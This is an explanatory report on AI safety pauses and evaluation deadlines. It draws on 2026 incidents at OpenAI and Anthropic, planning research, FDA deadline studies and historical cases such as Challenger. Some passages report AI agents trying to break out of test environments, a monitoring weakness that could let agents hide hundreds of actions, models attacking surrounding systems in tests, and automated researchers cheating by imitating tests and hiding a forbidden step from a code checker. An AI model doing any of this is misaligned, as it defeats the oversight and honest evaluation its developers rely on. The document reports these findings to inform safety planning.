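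Reports differ on when the September incident happened. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, but a Press Trust of India report from that month gives 20 September. If the later date is right and the pause began immediately, it lasted 11 days.

Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their test environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported other weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

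The Wall Street Journal's report on GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters relayed, came four weeks after OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) called the first Astra its "most aligned model to date". In tests that tempted models to attack surrounding systems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and the first Astra never did. OpenAI could not assume that GPT-6.1 Astra would behave as well, and the company's own tests reportedly showed that it behaved worse.

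### Rules written before and after the incidents

OpenAI slowed work on Astra under a rule it had already set in its Preparedness Framework for models at the Critical level. On 7 August, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, so it tightened security and left much of the work on hold until it could meet the new standard. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity.

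OpenAI therefore had a written reason to slow down before it had conclusive evidence. But it still had to work out what protection would be adequate, and it set many of the requirements while the work was paused. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company is rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023.

OpenAI was less prepared for the Hugging Face breach. It had an incident response plan, but it only began setting clearer rules after the breach. These covered when to escalate a warning, who could stop a test and who could approve a restart. Altman said the company had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The staff on call on 27 June could not have used a promise that general to decide whether to stop the test.

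Under the new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The alert on 27 June was genuine, so if it had counted as severe, the rule would have required a pause two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The rule still depends on monitors that agents cannot evade, so the weakness that METR and Redwood found matters.

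Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of its review, but it set most of the conditions for restarting them during the pause. Outside partners must now check that the environment is sealed before each test. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, tell the model what it may attack, and monitor it throughout. Anthropic could have required most of this earlier, since checking that an internet connection is closed requires no new research.

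The company had set conditions in advance for an earlier slowdown. In the spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous job. Most had done so by early summer. The criteria kept the security work from ending early, but they did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, because the planners had overlooked that risk.

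An improvised pause can also delay safety work. While Anthropic's cybersecurity tests were off, the company could not use them to measure what its new models could do. OpenAI reduced this problem by moving safety and alignment work into its more secure environments first. A second, independently secured test environment would be a better fallback, because testing could continue while staff repaired the first.

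### Amodei's case for another year or two

In his September essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risks from AI. Anthropic had called on 31 August for a coordinated slowdown. It distinguished this from pacing within one company, where managers put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

The pauses support part of his argument. Anthropic found many flawed training environments during its month without changes to them, and OpenAI found new security holes in September. But if the September incident happened on the 20th, OpenAI needed another broad pause only 23 days after restarting its largest run. Short pauses gave the companies time to fix the faults they found, but didn't prevent new ones. This is a reason to want more time, though it does not show how much a year or two would reduce the risk.

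One reply was that the pauses were too small. eWeek called OpenAI's summer pause "narrower than the word implies", because it covered only certain training. Even if the largest run was on hold from 20 July, when OpenAI traced the breach, that hold lasted 39 days. Another 11 days in September brings the total to 50, less than a seventh of a year, and other research continued for much of that time. The pauses provided far less extra time than Amodei wanted.

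The pauses may also have been too short to establish what went wrong. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to trace such incidents to their origins in training, which could take weeks or months. OpenAI restarted its largest run two days after publishing its technical report, while it was still reviewing how its staff had responded. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks to investigate its breaches, with an option to extend.

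Outsiders could verify little about the pauses. OpenAI did not answer when Shepparton News asked when its two-week pause had begun, and it announced its October restart 22 days after training resumed. Anthropic disclosed its training pause only after most of the work had resumed. Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause, but the public could not tell which company had paused first. Anthropic's later delay of its next model's pretraining was easier to examine because the company announced it before training began.

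Some critics suspected a commercial motive. Axios pointed out that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a short pause could make a company look responsible while giving up little. OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release only four days after restarting its largest run. But it also said the new security measures had caused substantial costs and research delays, and it gave up a planned product when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions suggest that safety concerns had a real effect. Without the original schedules and a record of the lost work, outsiders cannot tell how much the companies sacrificed.

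## What experiments and statistics show about deadlines

The incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic are not enough to establish whether haste contributed to the breaches, partly because they cover only a handful of events. Researchers in psychology and political science have studied time limits across dozens or hundreds of cases. The people in those cases faced some of the same problems as AI developers, such as estimating how long a task would take and deciding what to do as a deadline approached, although none of them were releasing an AI model.

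### How far people underestimate

The planning fallacy is the tendency to be confident that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described it in 1979, and *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) tested it on people with real work to finish.

Researchers telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were in the last semester of an honours thesis. Each student predicted when they would hand it in, then gave one date assuming everything went as well as possible and another assuming everything went as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived.

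| Prediction | Average days predicted | Average days taken | Share who finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

In a study of 37 students, theses took an average of 64% longer than the students' best estimates, and only 11 students finished by the date they had predicted. The real delay was greater, because the average leaves out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Fewer than half the students met even their worst-case date. A developer that plans around its staff's worst-case date may therefore still have too little slack.

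Students who predicted a longer time generally took longer. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77, where 1 is the maximum. An evaluation team's estimates may therefore be a good guide to which tests will take longest, even if all the dates are too early.

Buehler and colleagues ran four more studies, partly to find out why people are too optimistic. When participants thought aloud while making a prediction, they talked mainly about how the work ahead would go rather than how similar work had gone before. They also blamed earlier delays on outside, temporary causes, which gave them a reason to ignore those delays. In another study, the optimism disappeared when the researchers told participants to connect their past experience with their prediction.

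An evaluation team could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a software bug delays one evaluation, a busy laboratory the next, and a late checkpoint the one after that. Each problem looks like bad luck, so the team allows no time for such problems in its next plan. But if something goes wrong nearly every time, the plan should include time for it, even though nobody knows what it will be.

Students working alone on a thesis are very different from a team of paid specialists. Buehler and colleagues cite a closer comparison from 1970, in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long overhauls of power station equipment would take. *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same bias, lists studies that found it in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks. These findings do not show how large the bias is in AI evaluation, so a developer should not simply add 64%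 to its estimates.

Some underestimates are deliberate. Buehler and colleagues note that promoters of large public projects may give optimistic costs and dates to win political approval, and an AI company seeking investment could have a similar reason to promise an early launch. Reminding the planners of past delays won't help in that case, because they already know the date is unrealistic. The company would need an estimate from someone who doesn't benefit from an early date.

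Deadlines seem to get work finished. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students said they had finished about 68% of their projects later than they expected, but about 73% on the day of the deadline. The survey didn't measure the quality of their work, which is the main concern in a safety evaluation because testers can always meet a date by running fewer tests.

Researchers are still revising the evidence on how deadlines affect performance. In *Wertenbroch Response to Data Colada Posts 138 139*, Wertenbroch accepts that the record on one paper about deadlines needs correcting, and credits Data Colada, a blog that re-examines published research. Wertenbroch also cites a 2026 replication by Hyndman and Bisin that found demand specifically for costly deadlines. People who choose such deadlines presumably expect the cost to change how they work. This gives some support to binding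 deadlines that a company sets for itself, but does not show that they improve the work.

### Forecasting from past projects

Reference-class forecasting uses the record of similar projects to correct for this optimism. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes Kahneman and Lovallo's 2003 version, in which a planner collects a sample of similar projects, works out how widely their results varied, and compares the new project with them. Meta already uses a reference class of comparable models to predict a new model's capabilities, and a developer could use the same approach to predict how long an evaluation will take.

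Suppose a company has the following invented records of ten past evaluations, arranged from the smallest overrun to the largest.

| Evaluation | Planned working days | Actual working days | Actual ÷ planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 18 | 0.90 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| C | 20 | 21 | 1.05 |
| D | 20 | 22 | 1.10 |
| E | 15 | 18 | 1.20 |
| F | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| G | 10 | 14 | 1.40 |
| H | 20 | 30 | 1.50 |
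| I | 15 | 27 | 1.80 |
| J | 10 | 25 | 2.50 |

Staff expect the next evaluation to take 20 working days. Only two of the ten past evaluations finished within their planned time, so the record suggests a 20% chance of finishing in 20 days. Eight of the ten finished within 1.5 times their planned time. For an 80% chance of finishing, the company should therefore allow

20 × 1.5 = 30 working days.

Adding the average overrun would not be enough. The average ratio of actual to planned time is 1.37, which gives about 27 days, but only six of the ten evaluations finished within that ratio.

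Even 30 days is slightly optimistic, because ten cases are a small sample. If the next evaluation is like the others, its ratio is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all eleven, so the chance that it is no higher than evaluation H's is 8/11, or about 73%. To get above 80%, the company has to use evaluation I's ratio of 1.8, which gives a chance of 9/11, or about 82%, and a schedule of 36 days.

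Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and his co-authors have applied a simpler form of the method. They compared the predicted and actual costs of a large sample of projects, and a planner can use the comparison to decide how much to add to a new estimate. Their work shows that the method is practical for real projects. But it covered costs rather than completion dates, and a record of past errors doesn't prove that corrected forecasts are more accurate. To test that, a researcher would have to make corrected forecasts for new projects and compare them with the results.

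People also disagree about how much attention to pay to the details of the new project. *Planning Fallacy*, an online essay, recommends ignoring them and asking only how long similar projects took. It also recommends asking experienced outsiders, who it says are often much more accurate. The experiments support this only in part. In the last study by Buehler and colleagues, observers made more use of past experience than the people doing the work, but overestimated how long the work would take. The thesis students' estimates also contained information that a planner would lose by ignoring them. The calculation above uses both sources by correcting the staff's estimate from the record.

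The resulting schedule depends heavily on which past projects the planner considers similar. A company could include many evaluations of minor updates and get a reassuringly short schedule. Even an honest planner will find the choice difficult when models change quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR's usual measurement stopped being reliable, and earlier evaluations would have given planners little warning of the resulting delay.

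The records can be misleading if testers stop work on launch day. If evaluation B ended after ten days only because the company released the model, with several tests still to run, the table should list it as "more than 10 days", not as finished on time. Otherwise, a company that always launched on the planned date could record every evaluation as on time and conclude that its estimates were excellent.

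### Drug approvals just before a deadline

The closest statistical test of whether deadlines make safety decisions worse comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new drugs may go on sale. The agency had reviewed drugs for two decades without time limits when Congress passed a law in 1992 that changed the system. Drug companies now paid fees, and the FDA promised to complete nine out of ten reviews by a deadline. It had six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement or treat conditions that have no satisfactory treatment, and 12 months for other drugs. Congress shortened the 12-month limit to ten months in 1997. If the agency missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff.

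*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, it estimated the hazard of approval, which is the chance that the agency would approve a drug that month if it had not already done so. Under the six-month deadline, the hazard was about eight times as high in month six as in month four. By month eight it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Before the deadlines existed, approval was less likely in month six than in month four or month eight.

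For standard drugs, the peak came in month 12 under the original deadline and in month 10 after 1997, although the fall after month 10 was less clear. The shift is good evidence that the deadline caused the cluster, because a natural tendency for reviews to last a year would not have changed when Congress changed the deadline.

The claim that the clustered approvals were less safe is much more controversial. Carpenter published an earlier study with Zucker and Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if its label later received a prominent safety warning, known as a "black box" warning, or if it left the market for safety reasons. The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published corrected figures that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives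 the percentages in the table, and the odds ratios are calculated from them.

| Version | Severe problems, approved near deadline | Severe problems, other drugs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published, March 2008 | 14% | 3% | 5.3 |
| Corrected, July 2008 | 15% | 5% | 3.4 |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's own records were missing "a whole bunch". He released his raw data with a 151-page memo and maintained that the conclusion held.

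In their 2012 paper, Carpenter and colleagues repeated the test on 337 drugs, counting a drug as near the deadline if the FDA approved it in the final two months. They adjusted for the disease, the year, the drug's priority and novelty, and the company's experience. Drugs approved near the deadline had more safety alerts, 3.27 times the odds of a later black box warning, and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Companies also discontinued individual forms of these drugs, such as a particular dose, somewhat more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

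Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli rejected these results in *Time Enough for Safety*. They reported that the 2012 data contained several clear errors and the analysis left out obvious factors that could explain the link. After they cleaned the data and added those factors, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist and had written to the journal about the 2008 study, so he had an interest in defending the agency, but that does not make his objections wrong.

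Small errors matter because few drugs had severe problems. The corrected 2008 percentages mean that about 13 of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 11 of the 226 others had such problems. If three of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 12% and 6%, and the difference would no longer be statistically significant by the usual standard.

Difficult cases could also produce this pattern. Reviewers may use all the available time when they have doubts about a drug and finish easy reviews early. Riskier drugs would then cluster near the deadline even if haste did no harm. However, the comparison group also includes drugs approved after the deadline, which may have been the hardest cases. There is strong evidence that deadlines changed the timing of FDA approvals, but the evidence that they made approvals less safe is suggestive and disputed.

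Carpenter and colleagues explain that a careful agency might hurry because a missed deadline is obvious immediately and carries a definite penalty, whereas a bad decision may take years to come to light. AI developers have the same problem, because customers notice a late launch but may never learn about a dangerous ability that testers missed.

Carpenter and colleagues also suggest, based on records of the FDA's advisory committees, that haste may do most harm near the end of a review, when staff decide what the label should say and how to manage the drug's risks. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is the work on safeguards and documentation after the main tests. A developer could keep its full testing period and still rush this later work.

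The pressure on an AI developer also differs in other ways and is probably stronger. The FDA reviews other companies' products, and it had less reason to hurry once it had missed a deadline. A developer reviews its own product and may lose more sales with each week of delay. The FDA can also meet its deadline by refusing a drug, whereas a developer that sets a launch date assumes it will approve the product.

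The fees paid for more staff to help the FDA meet its deadlines, and its drug review centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. Many AI evaluators have had less time without a comparable increase in staff. Carpenter and colleagues also accept that deadlines might do more good than harm overall, since patients get useful drugs sooner. The same could be true for AI, though a dangerous model could harm people who never chose to use it.

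Collecting enough cases to repeat the drug study on frontier AI models would take years. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 15% and 5%, a researcher would need about 140 models in each group. A laboratory that releases a frontier model every 49 days produces about seven a year, so four such laboratories would need more than nine years to produce the 280 models needed. GovAI's list of 375 language model releases is long enough, but companies have disclosed the testing windows for only a small fraction of them.

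### A race between two players

An experiment can provide many more decisions to study than the record of AI releases. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a simplified AI race in pairs. In each round, players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so players did not know when it would end.

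Unsafe choices increased a player's own risk of a setback, which applied only if that player won or tied. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in six rounds out of ten would move 13 steps, three more than a rival who always chose Safe, and would have a 36% risk of a setback after winning.

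The results supported neither of the two main hypotheses that the researchers registered in advance. Players did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

After their main predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the two most complete versions of the analysis, an opponent's unsafe choice raised the odds by 83% and 90%. This was the most consistent result, but exploratory analyses are more likely to find patterns that arise by chance, so another experiment should test it.

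The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. That result was barely significant when the analysis included the player's first choice of the game (p = 0.048) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.113). For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the same analysis implies that being ahead slightly raised the odds of choosing Unsafe again. Falling behind may therefore encourage risk-taking, but apparently not in every player.

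The experiment also cannot show that competition made people less careful, because every pair competed under the same rules. The researchers would have needed a group who made the same choices without a rival. They nevertheless suggest that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure. They cite earlier contest experiments that give this some support, in which people took more risks when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took most of the prize.

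Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which strategies with higher payoffs are more likely to spread. It reproduced the broad differences between the risk groups. But the model fit the data best when payoffs had very little influence on which strategies spread and random change had a lot, so the fit is weak evidence that players were responding to the incentives.

If the effect of an opponent's choice is real, it matters for the clauses about rivals in developers' safety frameworks, because reliable evidence that a rival is being careful could encourage a company to stay careful too. But the players could see their opponent's last choice, while AI companies often cannot see what their rivals have chosen. A player's unsafe choice also raised only that player's own risk. On the other hand, a company, unlike the players, has lawyers, a board and a reputation to protect.

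### Whether AI can shorten the safety work

Developers may hope to fit safety work into shorter schedules by having AI do some of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in August 2026 on ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). Claude Opus 4.8 acted as the researcher. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes the model.

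For each fault, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to train the fault out of a small model, and wrote up the method before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent tried again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

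The score on each safety test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

If training raised a model's score from 0.6 to 0.8, the method had closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. For each fault, the researchers combined these fractions across tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that improved the scores on two tests but left a third unchanged therefore scored zero overall.

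The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. For every fault, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in longer simulated conversations the models trained with them did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, covering seven of the faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. For all seven faults, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to reach that result.

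The contest was unequal, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. Only the agents could see their scores and try again. Their result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it probably benefited from some luck. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, so the agents had very little to beat. On the other four, they took 8.6 hours on average. A better test would give human researchers the same scoring program and 48 hours.

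Automation looks cheap, however. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the chips for training, while eight hours of one researcher's time would cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues also detected cheating by the agents in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, which they excluded. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, while others built training data to imitate the test or hid a forbidden step from the program that checked their code. The 2.4% doesn't include any cheating that went undetected. A developer that used such agents to save time would have to spend some of that time checking their work.

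Most of these experiments used models far smaller than frontier models. In an early larger-scale trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the resulting model came close to the released version's alignment scores. Chen and colleagues caution that these scores cover only the ten faults they measured and do not show that the model was well aligned overall.

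They chose these faults partly because good tests for them already existed. Much of a safety timeline goes to work that has no reliable test yet, such as looking for unfamiliar dangerous abilities or finding out whether a model behaves well only because it knows it is being watched. Using an automated researcher for this work is also riskier, because people may not notice its mistakes.

The time automation saves depends on how much of the schedule it can speed up. Suppose safety work takes 12 weeks: four for fixing known faults and eight for designing tests, outside evaluation and the release decision. If automation makes the fixes eight times as fast, they take half a week and the whole schedule falls to 8.5 weeks. Even if the fixes took no time, the rest of the work would still take eight weeks.

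A company that immediately planned for 8.5 weeks would have no fallback if the automated fixes failed on the final model. It could instead keep the 12-week schedule and release the model earlier only if the fixes passed an independent test. It could also try the tools on several past models first, record how long the work took, including the checks for cheating, and use those times to plan the next evaluation.

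## Historical cases of planning failure

Accident inquiries and military archives record the meetings, warnings and arguments behind individual decisions, detail that is mostly missing from statistics on drug approvals and student deadlines.

A historical comparison with AI should involve the same causal link in both cases. For example, an accident that followed a hurried review is comparable only if a longer review would probably have caught the fault, and if hurried AI testing could miss a fault for a similar reason. The comparison must also include cases that went well. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on the programme's 25th flight, after 24 safe landings. NASA, the US space agency, flew shuttles 135 times and lost two.

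In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield (2022) warned AI researchers by describing two American weapons programmes that raced against rivals who were not racing. A reader objected that he had barely mentioned cases where a government underestimated its rival. For example, American officials expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in 1949, four years after the United States. Belfield accepted that critics could fault him for choosing cases by their outcome, but said he had wanted to give people a memorable cautionary example, not to show which mistake was more common.

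### Germany's war plan of 1914

In 1914 Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Its General Staff planned to send most of the army west, defeat France in about six weeks, and then move troops east by rail. The planners assumed that Russia would need several weeks before it could attack in strength, because its soldiers had to travel long distances on few railways.

France had fortified its border with Germany, so Germany planned to send its main force around the fortresses through Luxembourg and neutral Belgium. Alfred von Schlieffen, who led the General Staff until 1906, had wanted to cross the Netherlands as well. His successor, Helmuth von Moltke, dropped that part of the plan, so the army had to squeeze through a narrow corridor past the Belgian fortress city of Liège. The army needed Liège's railways, so it planned to attack the city within days of mobilisation,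 before most of the troops had assembled. Once Germany mobilised, diplomats had almost no time left to prevent a war, and the invasion of Belgium brought Britain into it.

German staff officers had timetabled thousands of trains in advance. They had also kept a plan for sending the main force east, but Moltke stopped updating it in 1913, so they had no current timetable for it when war came. On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser, who briefly and wrongly believed that Britain would keep France out of the war, asked Moltke to turn the army against Russia. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. Barbara Tuchman recounts in *The Guns of August* (1962) that a railway officer, Hermann von Staab, later argued that he could have moved four of the seven western armies east by mid-August.

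Russia's railway building, financed by French loans, was a warning. German officers followed it closely but did not prepare a fallback. Many concluded that their plan would stop working within a few years, and that if war had to come, it should come soon. A developer that sees its lead shrinking could reason the same way.

Russian armies entered East Prussia in mid-August, about two and a half weeks after Russia began to mobilise. Moltke sent two corps east from the western front. Germany won the Battle of Tannenberg before they arrived, and they were missing from the western front in September when French and British troops stopped the German advance at the Marne.

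Russia's early attack only partly explains why the offensive failed. The German armies in the west were also exhausted and far from their supplies, and Schlieffen himself had doubted that Germany had enough troops for so wide a march.

Historians also disagree about whether a fixed "Schlieffen Plan" existed. Terence Zuber argued in a 1999 article and a 2002 book that the plan, as usually described, was invented after the war. Hew Strachan largely accepted this, while Terence Holmes and Holger Herwig rejected it. If Zuber is right, the familiar story of generals trapped by one man's master plan is wrong. Either way, Germany had no up-to-date eastern plan in 1914. In the 1960s, Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders were pursuing world power, which would mean they chose to use the timetable more than they were trapped by it.

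A developer with no alternative to its release plan has the same weakness as Moltke. But a general who halted his mobilisation while his neighbours continued theirs risked invasion within weeks. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, resumed both times, and was able to absorb the consequences. AI schedules are, at least for now, much easier to stop than a mobilisation was, so lacking an alternative does less damage.

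### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In November a government panel warned President Eisenhower that the United States was falling behind. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear war planner, writes in a memoir quoted by Belfield that by the summer of 1958 the US Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961 and thousands later in the decade. If they were right, a surprise attack could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground.

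The same agencies had made a similar mistake a few years earlier. In 1956 they estimated the size of the Soviet bomber fleet from a count of the bombers at one airfield, without knowing that the whole fleet was there.

| | American estimate | Later count | American force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet long-range bombers, mid-1950s | Hundreds | About 30 of the main type in 1956; 93 ever built | More than 2,500 at its peak |
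| Soviet ICBMs, 1961 | Several hundred | Four, according to Ellsberg | About 40 |

Ellsberg's figure of four may be too low, since a declassified intelligence estimate from September 1961 put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The United States was ahead by either count.

The earlier bomber mistake and the doubts of the US Army and Navy were both reasons to distrust the high estimates of Soviet missile numbers, but the Air Force's view prevailed. The United States rushed to build ICBMs, which Belfield thinks brought their large-scale deployment forward by about five years. That estimate is speculative because the United States and the Soviet Union were already developing the missiles.

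One reader objected that Belfield was judging the decision with hindsight. When a country can't tell what a hostile rival is doing, and a mistake could be fatal, building missiles may be the sensible choice. Belfield agreed that the early decisions were defensible. He found it more striking that the build-up continued after officials learned in 1961 that the original estimate was wrong. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By then the programme had budgets, factories and political supporters, none of which depended on the estimate.

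Belfield feared that AI researchers would one day support a sprint towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of work, because they wrongly believed a rival was close. He and Christian Ruhl repeated the warning for policymakers in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), though they accepted that some sprints are justified and recommended gathering better intelligence before deciding. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) goes further, arguing that if the United States lowers its safety thresholds to adopt AI faster, adversaries could exploit the resulting flaws, so racing could weaken the country's defences.

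The main objection is that the winner may gain far more from AGI than from missiles. A country with 40 missiles could still deter one with 400 if some of the 40 would survive an attack. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that with AGI the advantage of coming first is so large that this balance disappears, and each side has a reason to launch an unsafe system before the other does. If that is true, underestimating a rival is more dangerous than it was in 1958, and a government might reasonably race on weaker evidence.

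But racing may also help the rival. Lawfare points out that knowledge about AI spreads easily, so a leader that speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Soviet spies also stole American bomb designs, but the Soviet Union still needed years to build a missile force.

The belief in a missile gap ended when satellites photographed the Soviet launch sites. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the picture won't show which model is training inside or how good its safeguards are. AI developers therefore have fewer ways to correct a false belief about a rival, so they could more easily repeat the mistake the United States made in 1958, when it overestimated the Soviet missile force.

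### Challenger and the flight rate

NASA promised that the Space Shuttle would make space travel routine and economical, which required frequent flights. In 1985 it projected 24 flights a year by 1990. It flew nine in 1985 and scheduled 15 for 1986. The National Academies later estimated that the three shuttles left after the Challenger accident could sustain eight to ten flights a year. At the same rate per shuttle, the original four could have flown about 11 to 13 times a year, roughly half the target.

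The Presidential Commission that investigated the Challenger accident found strain throughout the shuttle program. The two training simulators could support at most 12 to 15 flights a year. Challenger required about 300 parts, and technicians had taken 45 of them from other shuttles. Many contract workers had worked weeks of 72 hours or longer. Crew training was the last step in preparation, so every earlier delay shortened it, just as delays in training an AI model shorten its testing.

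The shrinking gap between flights is more relevant to the Challenger accident than the shortages of training time and spare parts, because the forecast training shortage affected later crews and the parts shortage did not make the boosters fail. NASA held Challenger's main readiness review on 15 January 1986, while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days later, too late for the formal review, inspectors found erosion in the O-rings of that shuttle's boosters. O-rings are rubber seals that keep hot gas from escaping through a booster's joints, and a failed O-ring destroyed Challenger.

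The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against flying if the O-rings were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Their evidence was only suggestive, because gas had leaked past the seals most seriously on the coldest flight but had also leaked on a flight at 75°F (24°C). The engineers couldn't quantify the risk when NASA managers asked them to.

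George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation against launching Challenger. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, reportedly asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April to launch. Mulloy later said that people had taken the remark out of context, and that he was objecting to a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Thiokol asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about half an hour. During the break, a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company then recommended launching. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the Presidential Commission that they had to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to prove it safe. Challenger broke apart shortly after liftoff the next day, killing all seven astronauts.

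The officials who gave final approval did not know about the engineers' objections. The Presidential Commission noted, in a chapter on NASA's "silent" safety programme, that nobody had invited a safety representative to the discussion. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer, and found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for a launch. The flight-rate target may have made managers less willing to wait, but this is an inference from their remarks and the general strain.

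The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the Challenger accident to the "normalization of deviance", an influential explanation that NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises. Under pressure to produce, and with each flight returning safely, managers gradually came to regard damage to the seals as normal. Six times in a row, Mulloy had waived a formal restriction on launching with the O-ring problem. On this account, a one-day delay would have saved Challenger, but the same managers might have lost another shuttle later.

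The comparison between Challenger and AI is fairest when testers have a specific worry, as Anthropic's did about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's proposal to require a safety case before further training would also make those who want to proceed show that it is safe, as Boisjoly thought they should. But AI testers often can't point to anything as specific as Thiokol's engineers could. The engineers could name the part and the temperature that worried them, and an extra day would have brought warmer weather.

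### Columbia and the space-station date

After Challenger, the Presidential Commission blamed a "relentless pressure" to fly more often and recommended that NASA match its flight rate to its resources, according to NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*. By 2002 the agency was under pressure again because it had promised to launch Node 2, a connecting module for the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The White House and Congress had put the station programme on probation, and NASA had to show that it could keep to a schedule and a budget. The plan required ten flights in 16 months.

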